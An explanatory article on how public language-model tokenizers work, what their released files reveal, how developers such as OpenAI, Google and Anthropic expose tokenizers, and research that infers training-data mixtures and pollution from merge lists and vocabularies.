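# The security of public tokenizers that anyone can run offline

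## How a tokenizer works and what its files contain

A tokenizer is a program, together with its data files, that converts text into the numbers a language model reads and converts the model's output numbers back into text. A public tokenizer is one whose working files anyone can download. Many developers publish theirs, including companies that sell access to a model but keep the model itself private. Anyone can run a public tokenizer offline on a laptop, so the developer receives no queries that it could log or refuse. The contents of the files determine what an attacker can do with the tokenizer.

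A token is a string of bytes or characters that a model treats as one unit. Each token has a number, its token ID, and the vocabulary is the full list of tokens a tokenizer can produce. In GPT-2, the language model OpenAI released in 2019, the text "Hello world" becomes the IDs 15496 and 995, as *Let’s Build the GPT Tokenizer* (2025) illustrates. Each ID then selects one row of the model's embedding table, a grid of learned values with a row for every one of the 50,257 tokens. The tokenizer's work ends at the row number, and the values in the row belong to the model. The numbering is private to each tokenizer: for SmolLM3, a small open model, the same two words are 9906 and 1917, according to Hugging Face's *Tokenization in Transformers v5* (2025). (Hugging Face is a company that hosts models and maintains widely used software for running them.)

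Most tokens are words or parts of words. A vocabulary of whole words would be enormous and still lack unfamiliar names, while a vocabulary of single letters would make every text very long. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015), in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*, studied this problem in translation systems, which at the time had fixed vocabularies of 30,000 to 50,000 words. Of the 100 rare words they examined in their German training data, 56 were compounds and 21 were names, and a system could translate most of these in parts if its vocabulary contained the parts.

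### From text to token IDs and back

OpenAI's *How to count tokens with tiktoken*, a guide to the company's open-source tokenizer library, uses the sample sentence "tiktoken is great!" The example here uses o200k_base, the tokenizer OpenAI uses for GPT-4o.

A typical tokenizer first normalises the text, for instance by lowercasing it or replacing variant forms of a character with a standard one. The o200k_base tokenizer leaves the sentence unchanged. The lowercase version of BERT, a Google model from 2018, turns "Héllò hôw are ü?" into "hello how are u?", as Hugging Face's *Normalization and pre-tokenization* shows.

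Pre-tokenisation then splits the text into word-like pieces, and later steps cannot create a token that spans more than one piece. The sample sentence splits into "tiktoken", " is", " great" and "!", with each space attached to the word after it. Other tokenizers split text differently. BERT discards spaces at this point, so a double space cannot be recovered, whereas GPT-2 keeps both spaces. T5, another Google model, splits only on spaces, so a comma stays attached to the word before it.

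Next, the tokenizer breaks each piece into its smallest units and merges them by rules it learned in training. Three of the four pieces become single tokens, while the unusual word "tiktoken" becomes three: "t", "ikt" and "oken". The vocabulary maps these six tokens to the IDs 83, 8251, 2488, 382, 2212 and 0. Many tokenizers then add special tokens, which are reserved for marking structure, such as the start or end of the input, and do not stand for ordinary text.

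Decoding is simpler than encoding. The program looks up each ID and joins the tokens, which in this case returns the original sentence exactly. BERT's tokenizer cannot do that because it has discarded the accents and extra spaces. A single token may not be readable on its own. In OpenAI's guide, a nine-character Japanese birthday greeting takes 14 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary and 8 in o200k_base, and in both, some tokens hold only part of one character's bytes.

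### Training BPE by hand

Most current tokenizers get their merging rules from byte-pair encoding (BPE), a data compression method that Philip Gage published in 1994 and Sennrich and colleagues adapted to text. Training starts with a vocabulary of single characters. The program counts every adjacent pair of tokens in the training corpus, merges the most frequent pair into a new token wherever it occurs, and counts again. It stops after a number of merges the developer chose in advance. The size of the final vocabulary is the number of starting characters plus the number of merges.

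Hugging Face's *Byte-Pair Encoding tokenization* uses a corpus small enough to work through on paper. The corpus contains "hug" 10 times, "pug" 5 times, "pun" 12 times, "bun" 4 times and "hugs" 5 times, so the starting vocabulary is the seven letters b, g, h, n, p, s and u. The first four rounds go as follows.

| Round | Counts of adjacent pairs | New token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | u+g 20, p+u 17, u+n 16, h+u 15, g+s 5, b+u 4 | ug |
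| 2 | u+n 16, h+ug 15, p+u 12, p+ug 5, ug+s 5, b+u 4 | un |
| 3 | h+ug 15, p+un 12, p+ug 5, ug+s 5, b+un 4 | hug |
| 4 | p+un 12, p+ug 5, hug+s 5, b+un 4 | pun |

Each merge changes the counts for the next round. The pair p+u starts in second place with 17 occurrences but never becomes a token, because merging "ug" removes five of them and merging "un" removes the other twelve. In round five, p+ug and hug+s tie at 5, and which pair merges next depends on how the software breaks ties. Hugging Face notes that its teaching code and production library break ties differently, so the same corpus can yield two different vocabularies.

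To encode a new word, the tokenizer splits it into characters and applies the merges in the order it learned them. The word "unhug" starts as u, n, h, u, g. The first merge joins the last two letters into "ug", the second joins the first two into "un", the third joins "h" and "ug" into "hug", and the fourth does not apply. The result is two tokens, "un" and "hug", even though the corpus never contained the word. If the seven letters have the IDs 0 to 6 and the merged tokens are numbered from 7 in the order they were learned, the model receives 8 and 9.

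The corpus has no "m", so the tokenizer replaces the "m" in "mug" with a special "unknown" token. GPT-2 avoids this by starting from the 256 possible values of a byte instead of letters, since any text on a computer is a string of bytes. Hugging Face's *Tokenization algorithms* breaks GPT-2's 50,257 tokens down into those 256 bytes, 50,000 merges and one special token that marks the end of a text.

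Two other methods are in use. WordPiece, the method behind BERT, also builds tokens by merging, but it scores each pair by dividing the pair's count by the product of the counts of its two parts, and merges the highest-scoring pair first. In the toy corpus, u+g scores 20/(36 × 20), or about 0.028, as does every other pair that contains u. The pair g+s scores 5/(20 × 5), or 0.05, so WordPiece merges it first, although BPE ranked it next to last. To encode a word, WordPiece takes the longest token in the vocabulary that matches the start of the word, then does the same with the remainder, rather than replaying its merges.

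Unigram, which T5 uses, instead starts with a large set of candidate tokens and repeatedly deletes the ones least useful for encoding the corpus, usually the bottom 10 to 20 per cent in each round. It deletes "pu" early because "pug" and "pun" can be spelled with other tokens, but keeps "ug" because three of the five words contain it. Each remaining token has a probability, and the tokenizer encodes a word by choosing its most probable split.

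### What a release contains

The contents of a tokenizer's files depend on its method. A WordPiece tokenizer needs only its vocabulary, and a Unigram tokenizer needs a vocabulary with a score for each token. A BPE release normally includes a vocabulary and a merge list, which records the joins made during training in order. BPE is the most common method, and models including Llama, Gemma and Qwen2 use it.

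The vocabulary pairs each token with its ID. It is enough to decode any sequence of IDs, and anyone can read through it for odd entries.

A vocabulary alone does not determine how to encode text. *Train It and Forget It* (Sawada and Goyal, 2025) illustrates this with the word "quantize" and one fixed vocabulary. Applying the merge list gives "qu", "an", "tize". Taking the longest match from the left gives "quanti", "z", "e", and searching for the fewest tokens gives "quant", "ize". If a developer encoded a model's training text with the merge list, the model's input should be split the first way. Sawada and Goyal also point out that the merge list contains strictly more information than the vocabulary, because it records which two pieces formed each token and the order of the merges. That order follows frequency in the tokenizer's training text, so researchers have used it to estimate what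 the text consisted of.

Sawada and Goyal treat the bare vocabulary as unordered and so less revealing, which is right only if the token IDs do not follow the order of training. In the toy example they do, so someone who knew only that "ug" is 7 and "un" is 8 could tell which merge came first. *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (Tong, Du and colleagues, 2025) relies on this kind of numbering, indexing each token by the training step that produced it. When IDs are numbered this way, deleting only the merge list from a release would not remove the order.

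The splitting rules, often written as a search pattern, specify how the program normalises and pre-tokenises text. These rules change the output. GPT-2's tokenizer encodes "2 + 2 = 4" as five tokens because it can join a space to the digit after it. The o200k_base tokenizer keeps spaces and digits apart, so it encodes the same text as seven tokens.

Special tokens have their own list. *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) defines them as tokens that developers specify by hand and that typically bypass the pre-tokenisation applied to ordinary text. Developers add them to the vocabulary separately from BPE training, assign them IDs, and teach the model their meaning by including them in the model's training data.

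Releases of chat models often also include a chat template, a short script that flattens a conversation into one sequence. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* explains that this is needed because a chat model continues a sequence of tokens, like any other language model of its kind. The template for SmolLM3 starts each turn with a special token, followed by the speaker's role, the message and a closing special token. At the end, it opens a turn for the assistant, which the model then fills in. Hugging Face warns that the spacing and special tokens must match the format used in the model's training.

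This formatting adds tokens to a prompt, and outsiders can account for them. OpenAI's guide gives a formula for several of its chat models that adds three tokens for each message and three more to open the reply. For a sample conversation sent to GPT-4o, the offline calculation gave 124 tokens, the same number OpenAI's service reported. The formula matched exactly for the models OpenAI tested, but OpenAI calls it an estimate that may change from model to model, so it may not be exact for later ones.

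### Training the tokenizer apart from the model

Developers train the tokenizer separately, before the model, with different software and often different data. Land and Bartolo say developers usually train it on a smaller dataset, which ideally resembles the model's own. GPT-NeoX's developers trained both the tokenizer and the model on the same collection of text, the Pile. Some developers reuse another model's tokenizer instead of training one. GPT-J, from the research group EleutherAI, and Microsoft's Phi-2 both use GPT-2's tokenizer, and the open model OLMo uses the one built for GPT-NeoX.

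Tong and colleagues make a stronger claim, that a tokenizer's training data is typically representative of the model's. They list Llama, Gemini, GPT-3, Nemotron and DeepSeek as models whose tokenizers were trained on the model's pre-training data. They qualify the GPT-3 example, noting that GPT-3 reused GPT-2's tokenizer, which OpenAI had trained on WebText, only one of the collections that later went into GPT-3.

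A small sample can represent a large corpus well, so a tokenizer trained on a sample of a model's training data can still be good evidence of what that data contains. A borrowed tokenizer is much weaker evidence, because its files describe text that someone else collected, perhaps years earlier. Anyone who infers a model's training data from its tokenizer has to establish whether the tokenizer was borrowed. A mismatch between the tokenizer's training text and the model's can also leave the vocabulary with tokens the model hardly ever saw in training.

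Training a tokenizer takes little computing power compared with training a model, since BPE only involves counting and merging. Tong and colleagues trained tokenizers from scratch, with vocabularies of up to 200,000 tokens, on half of the 4,133 websites in a dataset of about 1.7 million pages. These tokenizers compressed text about as well as the commercial ones they were compared with. The team studied tokenizers partly because pre-training a large language model for the same kind of experiment would have cost far too much. The software has also become easier to use. Hugging Face's redesigned library lets a user take the design of Llama's tokenizer, including its splitting rules and special tokens but not its vocabulary, and train it on any text with a single command.

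Running a finished tokenizer involves no neural network and none of the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine what a model does. OpenAI's library needs an internet connection once, to download the files for an encoding, and then works offline. OpenAI still maintains the library, and *tiktoken 0.14.0* (Jain, 2026), released in August, describes it as a tokenizer for use with OpenAI's models.

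GPT-4o, whose tokenizer encoded the sample sentence above, is a black-box model. OpenAI has not released its weights, and outsiders can use it only through the company's service. However, anyone can inspect its full tokenizer offline and see that " great" is token 2212, which selects row 2212 of the model's embedding table, but the tokenizer's files don't contain the values in that row.

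## Who publishes tokenizers, why, and what each form of access allows

Some companies that sell access to private models release less of their tokenizers than OpenAI did for GPT-4o. How much a company releases determines what outsiders can work out and whether the company can observe them doing it.

### Four levels of access

The most open form of access is a public tokenizer, which anyone can run offline. A more restrictive form is a hosted service that returns the token IDs for each text a user submits. A hosted count endpoint returns only the number of tokens. A developer can also offer none of these.

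| Access | What an outsider can compute | What the developer can log or control |
|---|---|---|
| Downloadable files | The split, token IDs and count for any text; the full vocabulary; usually the merge list, for BPE | The download, but nothing the user does afterwards |
| Hosted service returning token IDs | The split, token IDs and count for each submitted text | Every submitted text and the account behind it; the developer can limit or refuse requests |
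| Count endpoint | The number of tokens in each submitted text | The same as for a service returning token IDs |
| Nothing | Only what the model's replies and bills reveal | Every request to the model |

The developer of a public tokenizer can observe only the downloads. OpenAI's tiktoken library fetches its vocabulary from a public web address, as a reply in the forum thread *NewConnectionError keeps coming up over a .tiktoken file* explains, so OpenAI could count the downloads. Some developers ask users to register first. *The African Language Tax* (Somide, 2026) compares how many tokens different languages need, and repeating the full comparison requires an account credential for three of the tokenizers: Llama 3.1, Llama 4 and Gemma 4. Registration identifies the person who downloads the files, but that person can pass them on. One volunteer-made program, described in Docs.rs' *gemini-tokenizer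 0.2.0*, has a complete Google vocabulary file built in, so its users never contact Google.

The developer of a hosted service receives every text and can tie it to an account. Anthropic lets customers count tokens for free but, as of October 2025, caps the rate at 100 requests a minute for the lowest customer tier and 8,000 for the highest. Even the lowest cap allows 144,000 counts a day, so it slows a large study without preventing it. A developer may also promise not to keep the texts. *Penghitungan token*, the Indonesian edition of Anthropic's counting guide, states that the company does not store this data after replying to customers with a zero-data-retention agreement. Anthropic can still refuse those customers' requests, but it has no stored text to review later.

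Companies that charge by the token usually report the count with each reply, so few paid services give outsiders no information about token counts. Google Cloud's *List and count tokens* shows a reply to "Why is the sky blue?" that reports a prompt count of 6. An outsider could collect counts this way without a count endpoint, but would have to pay for each one.

### What current developers release

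OpenAI publishes tokenizer files and runs an endpoint that counts tokens. Its software includes a table that matches models to encodings, which is what OpenAI calls particular tokenizers. A copy of the table in Gemfury's *tiktoken / model.py* assigns o200k_base to GPT-4o, o1 and o3, and the older cl100k_base to GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. According to a comment in the code, an online service will probably replace the table. Outsiders would then have to ask OpenAI which encoding a model uses.

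OpenAI added GPT-5 to tiktoken in version 0.11.0, according to the changelog in openSUSE's *File tiktoken-0.12.0.obscpio of Package python-tiktoken*. Somide and a third-party library, Docs.rs' *tiktoken rs*, both give its encoding as o200k_base, though the changelog does not name the encoding. GPT-5's tokenizer is therefore public, and it is the same one that encoded "tiktoken is great!" earlier.

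It is less clear which tokenizer the GPT-6 family uses. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* explains how to move an application to the new models but doesn't name a tokenizer or encoding. An outsider could test for o200k_base by sending varied texts to the count endpoint and comparing the results with local counts. A constant difference would probably come from message formatting. If the difference changed with the wording, GPT-6 would probably have a new tokenizer. Without that comparison or a statement from OpenAI, one should not assume that findings about o200k_base apply to GPT-6.

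Google offers more forms of access than OpenAI. Its software kit includes a local tokenizer, and Google also runs a count endpoint and a hosted service that returns token IDs. The ID service is available only through Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform for businesses, according to a guide hosted by Mintlify.

In its guide, Google runs the local tokenizer for Gemini 3.5 Flash and prints the ID and text of each token, so Somide is wrong to list that tokenizer as opaque and to write that Google has not publicly released Gemini's tokenizer. Google may have added that model after Somide's study, which dates from June 2026. However, a year earlier, Google Cloud's *tokenizer* (2025), a Go package, already let users download a tokenizer for Gemini 1.5 Flash and count tokens locally. Somide used Google's count endpoint, which does not show how the text is split into tokens, and seems to have missed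 the other routes.

Google's local tokenizer reportedly uses the 262,144-token vocabulary of Gemma 3, one of Google's open models. The volunteer-made program's documentation makes this claim for all Gemini models, but the program lists only Gemini 2.0, Gemini 2.5 and a preview of Gemini 3 Pro. The claim is credible for those models because the program's developers copied the list and the matching of models to tokenizers from Google's software. Google also documents local counting for Gemini 1.5 and 3.5 Flash, which are not on the list, but that does not establish that either uses Gemma 3's vocabulary.

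Google's guide also shows different token IDs for the same text and model, without explaining why. In its examples for Gemini 3.5 Flash, the hosted service and the local tokenizer both split "What's the longest word in the English language?" into the same eleven tokens, but the hosted IDs begin 1841, 235303 and the local ones 3689, 236789. The hosted IDs also appear under sample code for Gemini 2.5 Flash, so Google may have reused output from an older model. Anyone who needs exact IDs can run both versions and compare them.

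Anthropic's token-counting endpoint returns only counts, for all its active models. When the endpoint was in beta, Anthropic listed models from the Claude 3 and 3.5 families. An outsider can use counts alone to detect a change of tokenizer and check the developer's description of it. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in 2026, it said the model's new tokenizer would turn the same input into roughly 1.0 to 1.35 times as many tokens. Willison (2026), in *Claude Token Counter, now with model comparisons*, submitted one long prompt to the endpoint for the new model and its predecessor and got 7,335 and 5,039 tokens, a ratio of 1.46. A 30-page PDF gave a ratio of only 1.08, though two documents are a small sample. A later section covers researchers' attempts to reconstruct withheld tokenizers from limited access.

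Developers who release a model's weights usually release its tokenizer too. Somide could inspect the tokenizers of Llama 4, Gemma 4, Qwen 3, DeepSeek-V3 and several other open models. Docs.rs' *tiktoken 3.7.1*, a third-party library not connected to OpenAI's tiktoken, bundles 17 encodings from eight developers, including the Chinese companies Moonshot, Zhipu and MiniMax. An outsider can use this one library to compare those developers' tokenizers offline.

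### Reasons developers give

OpenAI's *Counting tokens* recommends counting tokens before sending a request to estimate costs, keep the prompt within the context window (the maximum number of tokens a model can handle at once), and send short prompts to faster models. Anthropic gives similar reasons, including managing costs and choosing a model. The context window of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most capable model, holds 1,050,000 tokens, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

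These purposes do not explain why a company would publish the tokenizer files, because a count endpoint serves all of them. For a complete request, the endpoint is often more accurate than a local tokenizer. OpenAI says its endpoint returns the exact count the model will receive, including the tokens that mark roles and message boundaries. Its local library cannot handle images or files, and the tokens that tool descriptions add are hard to count locally. Anthropic calls its own endpoint's result an estimate that may differ slightly from the actual number.

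Local files have a clearer advantage when a program needs many counts. Google says it offers local counting because its count service can use a lot of memory on large prompts. Developers also want speed. In the Google developer forum thread *Can we please get an offline token-counter so RAG chunkers can work*, cndg described a program that cuts documents into passages short enough for a model to process. The developer complained that calling Google's service to get a count for each possible cut slowed the work enormously and used up the account's request limit. At 100 requests a minute, checking 10,000 passages would take an hour and 40 minutes. A later reply pointed to Google's new local tokenizer. The thread shows that customers wanted one, but not that their requests led Google to release it.

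A customer who wants accurate local counts needs the particular model's tokenizer, because another company's is a poor substitute. LiteLLM, which makes software that forwards requests to many model providers, used to estimate counts with tiktoken when a provider's count was unavailable. LiteLLM's *Token Counting* explains that the company stopped because the estimate was sometimes very different from the correct count.

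Google says it returns token IDs for a separate reason, to help users troubleshoot prompts and analyse how a model behaves. Some services also accept token IDs in settings, such as one that makes a chosen token more or less likely in a reply. Users need the ID to use such a setting, but they could get it from a hosted service that returns IDs instead of running the tokenizer offline. Attackers have also used these settings, as a later section explains.

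### Reasons users and researchers give

A customer can use a count endpoint to predict a bill, but the count comes from the same company that sends the bill. A public tokenizer lets the customer check the count independently. This matters when a company changes its tokenizer without changing its prices. Opus 4.7 costs the same per token as its predecessor, at $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, but Willison expected it to cost around 40 per cent more in practice because of its new tokenizer.

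Users cannot verify the whole bill with a public tokenizer, though. Many current models generate reasoning before they answer, and OpenAI charges for the reasoning tokens as output even though they do not appear in the answer. In one sample reply in Google's guide, the answer takes 569 tokens and the reasoning takes 1,132. A user with the tokenizer could confirm the first number from the text of the answer, but would need the full text of the reasoning to confirm the second.

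Privacy is a stronger argument for releasing the files. A hospital or law firm can count the tokens in a confidential document without sending it to anyone. A zero-data-retention agreement gives some of the same protection, but the customer still has to send the text to the company and trust it to delete it. A public tokenizer gives attackers the same privacy, and the developer cannot limit that privacy to legitimate users.

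Researchers also want tokenizers because companies charge by the token, and some languages need far more tokens than others. Somide measured this difference using collections of sentences professionally translated into many languages. The study divides each language's tokens per word by the figure for English and calls the result the language's premium. The main comparison covered 19 African languages and 11 tokenizers, and every language had a premium above 1 on every tokenizer.

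| Language | Tokens per word (o200k_base) | Premium over English |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1.22 | 1.00 |
| Hausa | 1.64 | 1.35 |
| Yoruba | 2.26 | 1.85 |
| Zulu | 2.75 | 2.26 |
| Amharic | 8.97 | 7.36 |
| Bambara in N'Ko script | 10.86 | 8.92 |

Somide also uses the premiums to estimate the yearly cost of a GPT-5 service that answers a million questions a month, with 1,000 words in each question and each answer. The estimate is $182,669 in English and $1,345,279 in Amharic.

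The exact costs are unreliable because Somide treats the premium as the extra tokens needed to express the same meaning, but calculates it from tokens per word. A translation may use more or fewer words than the original. Suppose a 1,000-word English text became 700 words in Zulu, which packs a lot of grammar into each word. The Zulu version would take 1,925 tokens and the English 1,220, a ratio of 1.58 instead of 2.26. Comparing total tokens for the same sentences would have avoided this problem. Somide acknowledges that the word counts inflate the figures for languages such as Zulu. The study also reports tokens per character and per byte, and the Ethiopic script of Amharic and the N'Ko script still need the most tokens by those measures, so the gap between scripts is real.

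Somide argues that companies should publish their vocabularies, or at least token statistics for each language, because independent auditing is impossible with counts alone. The study goes too far in claiming that someone building a Yoruba or Amharic service on Claude cannot know whether the premium is 1.5 or 7. The builder can submit the same text in the two languages being compared to Anthropic's free count endpoint and compare the totals. Anthropic's small additions for formatting would barely affect the result for a long text. The builder can do this offline for the Gemini models that Google's local tokenizer supports.

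Somide's complaint is stronger, however, when the question is why a premium is high, because token counts don't show the cause. Qwen 3's premium for N'Ko is 5.96, while the other ten tokenizers range from 8.62 to 8.92, including Gemma 4's, which has a much larger vocabulary. Somide infers that Qwen's vocabulary must include some N'Ko tokens, which anyone can check by searching the published vocabulary. Nobody outside Anthropic can search Claude's vocabulary, so an outside researcher could measure its premium but would have to guess at the cause.

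### Tokenizers that come with open weights

Developers who release a model's weights have little choice but to release its tokenizer too. A different tokenizer would select the wrong rows of the embedding table, making the weights practically useless. This explains why the tokenizers of Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek are public.

Releasing an open model can also expose a private model's tokenizer. OpenAI's open gpt-oss models use a tokenizer called o200k_harmony, which Somide describes as having the same text vocabulary as o200k_base. Even if OpenAI had never published tiktoken, releasing gpt-oss would have revealed how GPT-5 splits ordinary text. Similarly, the volunteer-made Gemini program takes its vocabulary file from Google's public code for Gemma. A company that wants to withhold a private model's tokenizer would therefore have to give its open models a different one.

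Anthropic's counting guide does not explain why Anthropic returns only a number. Somide calls the lack of access a transparency problem but does not offer a motive. Others have suggested that secrecy protects training data or makes attacks harder. These arguments, which a later section tests, are not Anthropic's own explanation.

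## What the merge order reveals about the mix of training data

People who argue that keeping a tokenizer secret protects its training data rely partly on data mixture inference, which estimates what share of the training text came from each language, or from domains such as code, books and web pages. *Data Mixture Inference* (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduced the technique for BPE tokenizers. An outsider needs the merge list, the splitting rules and some sample text to use it. It estimates only proportions, so it cannot show whether the corpus included a particular dataset.

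### A worked example

BPE always merges the most frequent pair, so each merge is evidence that the pair was at least as common as any other at that point. The 52nd merge in GPT-4o's tokenizer joins a semicolon to a line break, a common way to end a line of code. A corpus of novels would not have produced that merge so early.

Suppose a corpus contains only English and code. English makes up an unknown share a, and code makes up 1 − a. An outsider takes equal-sized samples of each and counts how often three pairs occur.

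| Pair | Per unit of English | Per unit of code | Per unit of the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| th | 10 | 2 | 10a + 2(1 − a) = 2 + 8a |
| | 1 | 8 | a + 8(1 − a) = 8 − 7a |
| in | 6 | 1 | 6a + (1 − a) = 1 + 5a |

If the tokenizer merged "th" before "()", then "th" was at least as common as "()". That means 2 + 8a was at least 8 − 7a, so a, the English share of the corpus, is at least 0.4. If it then merged "()" before "in", 8 − 7a was at least 1 + 5a, so a is at most 7/12, or about 0.58. English therefore made up between 40 and 58 per cent of the corpus. The first merge also implies that "th" was at least as common as "in", but that is true for any mixture of these two samples, so it doesn't narrow the range.

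Later merges narrow the range. Once "()" is a token, it can form new pairs, such as "()" followed by a semicolon. Suppose this pair occurs 7 times per unit of code and never in English. If the tokenizer merged "in" third, then the count of "in", 1 + 5a, was at least the count of the new pair, 7 − 7a, so a is at least 0.5. Together, the three merges place the English share between 50 and 58 per cent.

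### From inequalities to an estimate

A real merge list has tens of thousands of entries, and each entry gives one inequality for every other pair the tokenizer could have merged at that step. Hayase and colleagues apply the merges in order to a sample of each category of data and recount the pairs after each merge.

The samples differ from the tokenizer's actual corpus, so the inequalities can contradict each other. In the example, a fourth merge might imply that a is at least 0.6, although the second merge limits it to 7/12. At 0.6, "()" would occur 3.8 times per unit of text and "in" 4.0 times, so the second inequality would fail by 0.2. Hayase and colleagues permit such failures but make the total as small as possible. For the merge at step t and any competing pair p, they require that

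frequency of the merged pair + v(t) + v(p) ≥ frequency of p

The frequencies are averages over the categories, weighted by the unknown shares. The allowances v(t) and v(p) cannot be negative. A large v(t) suggests that the merged pair was unusually common in the tokenizer's real corpus, and a large v(p) suggests that p is too common in the estimated mixture. The solver picks the shares and allowances that minimize the total allowance. Every expression is a sum of unknowns multiplied by known numbers, so this is a linear program, which existing software can solve.

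The full program would be too large to solve, because the number of inequalities grows with the cube of the vocabulary size. Hayase and colleagues used at most the first 30,000 merges. They started from equal shares, found the inequalities those shares violated, solved the program with only those, and repeated this until no violations remained. This took a few minutes for easy cases and up to a day for commercial tokenizers, without specialised chips.

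### Accuracy when the answer is known

To test the method, Hayase and colleagues trained 100 tokenizers for each setting on 10 GB of text mixed in random proportions. They estimated those proportions from samples of up to 1 GB per category, drawn from the same sources. They report the average squared error on a logarithmic scale, which the table converts to a typical error in percentage points. One simple method measures how compactly the tokenizer encodes each category, and the other counts how many vocabulary entries belong to each category.

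| Categories in the mixture | Random guess | Better of the simple methods | Linear program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 natural languages | 20 | 8.7 | 0.02 |
| 112 natural languages | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.01 |
| 5 programming languages | 20 | 5.4 | 0.06 |
| 5 domains (web, books, Wikipedia, academic, code) | 20 | 14 | 1.3 |

The method separates languages almost perfectly because they have different words. It separates domains much less accurately, since English books and English web pages contain mostly the same words at slightly different rates.

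These tests are also easier than real use, because the outsider's samples came from the same sources as the tokenizer's corpus. Hayase and colleagues repeated the test for mixtures of ten languages, training the tokenizers on web text but counting pairs in Wikipedia. The typical error rose from about 0.015 to 1.7 percentage points, compared with 12 for a random guess. In another test, they left up to 50 of the 112 languages out of the analysis. The estimates for the remaining languages got worse as the missing share grew, but remained much more accurate than random guesses.

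The attack's accuracy also depends on the type of tokenizer. The Llama, Gemma and Mistral tokenizers merge characters instead of bytes. Hayase and colleagues write that this does not affect the attack, but in their test on character-based tokenizers the typical error was about 0.9 percentage points, some 60 times the error for byte-based ones. They suspect the cause is languages with many characters, because their merges come later in the list. An error of one point is small for a language that makes up a third of the corpus, but it is twice the share of a language that makes up half a per cent.

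### Estimates for commercial tokenizers

Hayase and colleagues then analysed ten released tokenizers, dividing the training data into 111 languages other than English, four domains of English, and code. The table gives their 2024 estimates for eight of the tokenizers, as percentages of each tokenizer's corpus. The English figure includes books.

| Tokenizer | English | Code | Other languages | Books |
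|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 99 | 1 | 0 | 15 |
| GPT-3.5 | 34 | 63 | 3 | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 28 | 33 | 39 | 7 |
| Llama | 49 | 19 | 32 | 23 |
| Llama 3 (added merges only) | 21 | 30 | 48 | 8 |
| Mistral | 58 | 26 | 17 | 22 |
| Mistral NeMo | 35 | 18 | 47 | 10 |
| Claude 1 and 2 | 39 | 58 | 4 | 17 |

The Claude row is only of historical interest, since Anthropic published that tokenizer but withheld the one for Claude 3. Hayase and colleagues suggest that Anthropic replaced it because the old corpus lacked other languages. The GPT-4o row is still relevant because GPT-5 uses the same tokenizer. However, the estimate describes a corpus OpenAI assembled by 2024, so it is not evidence of what the company added for GPT-5.

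Some of the estimates match what developers disclosed. OpenAI filtered GPT-2's corpus to English, and Meta named only languages in Latin or Cyrillic script for Llama, whose tokenizer shows no Chinese, Arabic or Hindi. The figures for books are more doubtful. Hayase and colleagues estimate that books made up 7 to 26 per cent of every corpus they studied, including 15 per cent of GPT-2's, although OpenAI did not list books as a source. They note that OpenAI found some books in that data and suggest there were more. But the book estimates are surprisingly high for every tokenizer, which could equally be a result of the method. Their sample of web text may differ from the developers' in a way that makes the corpora seem to contain more books than they did. The domain test cannot rule this out, because it used the same sources for training and counting.

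### Polluted entries in GPT-4o's vocabulary

Single vocabulary entries can also be evidence of what the training data contained. A phrase of several characters becomes one token only if it was frequent enough for the tokenizer to learn every merge that builds it. *Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models* (2024) summarises a press report by Zeyi Yang that spam, pornography and gambling had polluted GPT-4o's Chinese vocabulary. Tianle Cai, a PhD student at Princeton, took the entries as a sign that OpenAI may not have cleaned its Chinese data properly.

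In *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had Chinese speakers label the roughly 1,660 tokens that contain more than two Chinese characters. The labellers classed 773 of them, or 46.6 per cent, as polluted, including 459 about gambling and 219 about pornography. The definition of polluted covers anything "undesirable, uncommon, or useless", including phrases as mild as "watch online", but gambling and pornography alone account for 41 per cent of all the labelled tokens.

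Using a language model trained on these labels, Zhang and colleagues found far less pollution in other vocabularies. The model flagged 48 tokens in Qwen's and 17 in DeepSeek-V3's, some of them ordinary phrases such as "play game". It flagged none in GPT-4's older vocabulary, which Zhang and colleagues say may indicate a clean corpus. That doesn't follow, because Hayase and colleagues put the Chinese share of that tokenizer's corpus at 0.0 per cent, and a corpus with almost no Chinese would produce few long Chinese tokens, polluted or not.

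The team also tried to estimate how much training text was polluted. Common tokens tend to get low IDs, so the team trained tokenizers on four open collections and fitted a curve relating a token's ID to its frequency. They tested the curve on mC4, a public multilingual web collection, and estimated that 3.13 per cent of its Chinese text was polluted. The true figure was 2.14 per cent, so the estimate had the right order of magnitude but was about 46 per cent too high.

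Zhang and colleagues then applied the curve to GPT-4o, where the name of a Japanese adult-film performer is token 185,946, and estimated that pages related to her made up about 0.5 per cent of the training data. When they mixed such pages into the Pile at that rate and trained a new tokenizer, the name became token 181,497, close to the original. This is a useful check of the arithmetic, but a corpus unlike the Pile could need a different rate to produce the same ID. They call the result speculation and say they cannot verify it.

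They also describe the 0.5 per cent both as a share of the training data and as a share of its Chinese part, so it is unclear which they mean. Hayase and colleagues estimate that Chinese made up 0.8 per cent of the tokenizer's corpus. If so, 0.5 per cent of the whole corpus would mean that pages related to one performer made up over 60 per cent of the Chinese text. The second reading is more believable, and would put those pages at about 0.004 per cent of the whole corpus.

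A second claim, that the name appears about 2.6 times as often as a common Chinese word for "hello", looks like a mistake. The greeting is token 188,633, so the two IDs differ by less than 2 per cent and their estimated frequencies on the curve are nearly the same. But Zhang and colleagues' formula also multiplies each frequency by the token's length in bytes. The name has five characters and the greeting has two, which accounts for a factor of 2.5. The name would therefore take up about 2.6 times as much text but appear about equally often, which is still strange for a corpus of ordinary Chinese.

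Even an accurate frequency for a phrase does not give the number of bad websites in the corpus. Zhang and colleagues found a news page in mC4 that was mostly normal but had spam at the top and bottom, and one gambling phrase appeared 67 times on the page. A few thousand such pages could push a phrase into the vocabulary even if the corpus contained no gambling sites.

The first author has since improved the method with a partly different team, which includes members of Alibaba's Qwen group. *Can Released LLM Vocabularies Support Token-Level Estimation of Hidden Corpora?* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) fits several curves instead of one and weights each by how many known tokens lie near it. The method can estimate the frequency of any token and add up the estimates for a language or domain. In the best settings, the average error was about 3 per cent of the true value, both in controlled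 tests and for the tokenizer of SmolLM. The choice of known text still matters. Fitting the curves to text from a single domain gave average errors of 8 to 24 per cent, depending on the domain.

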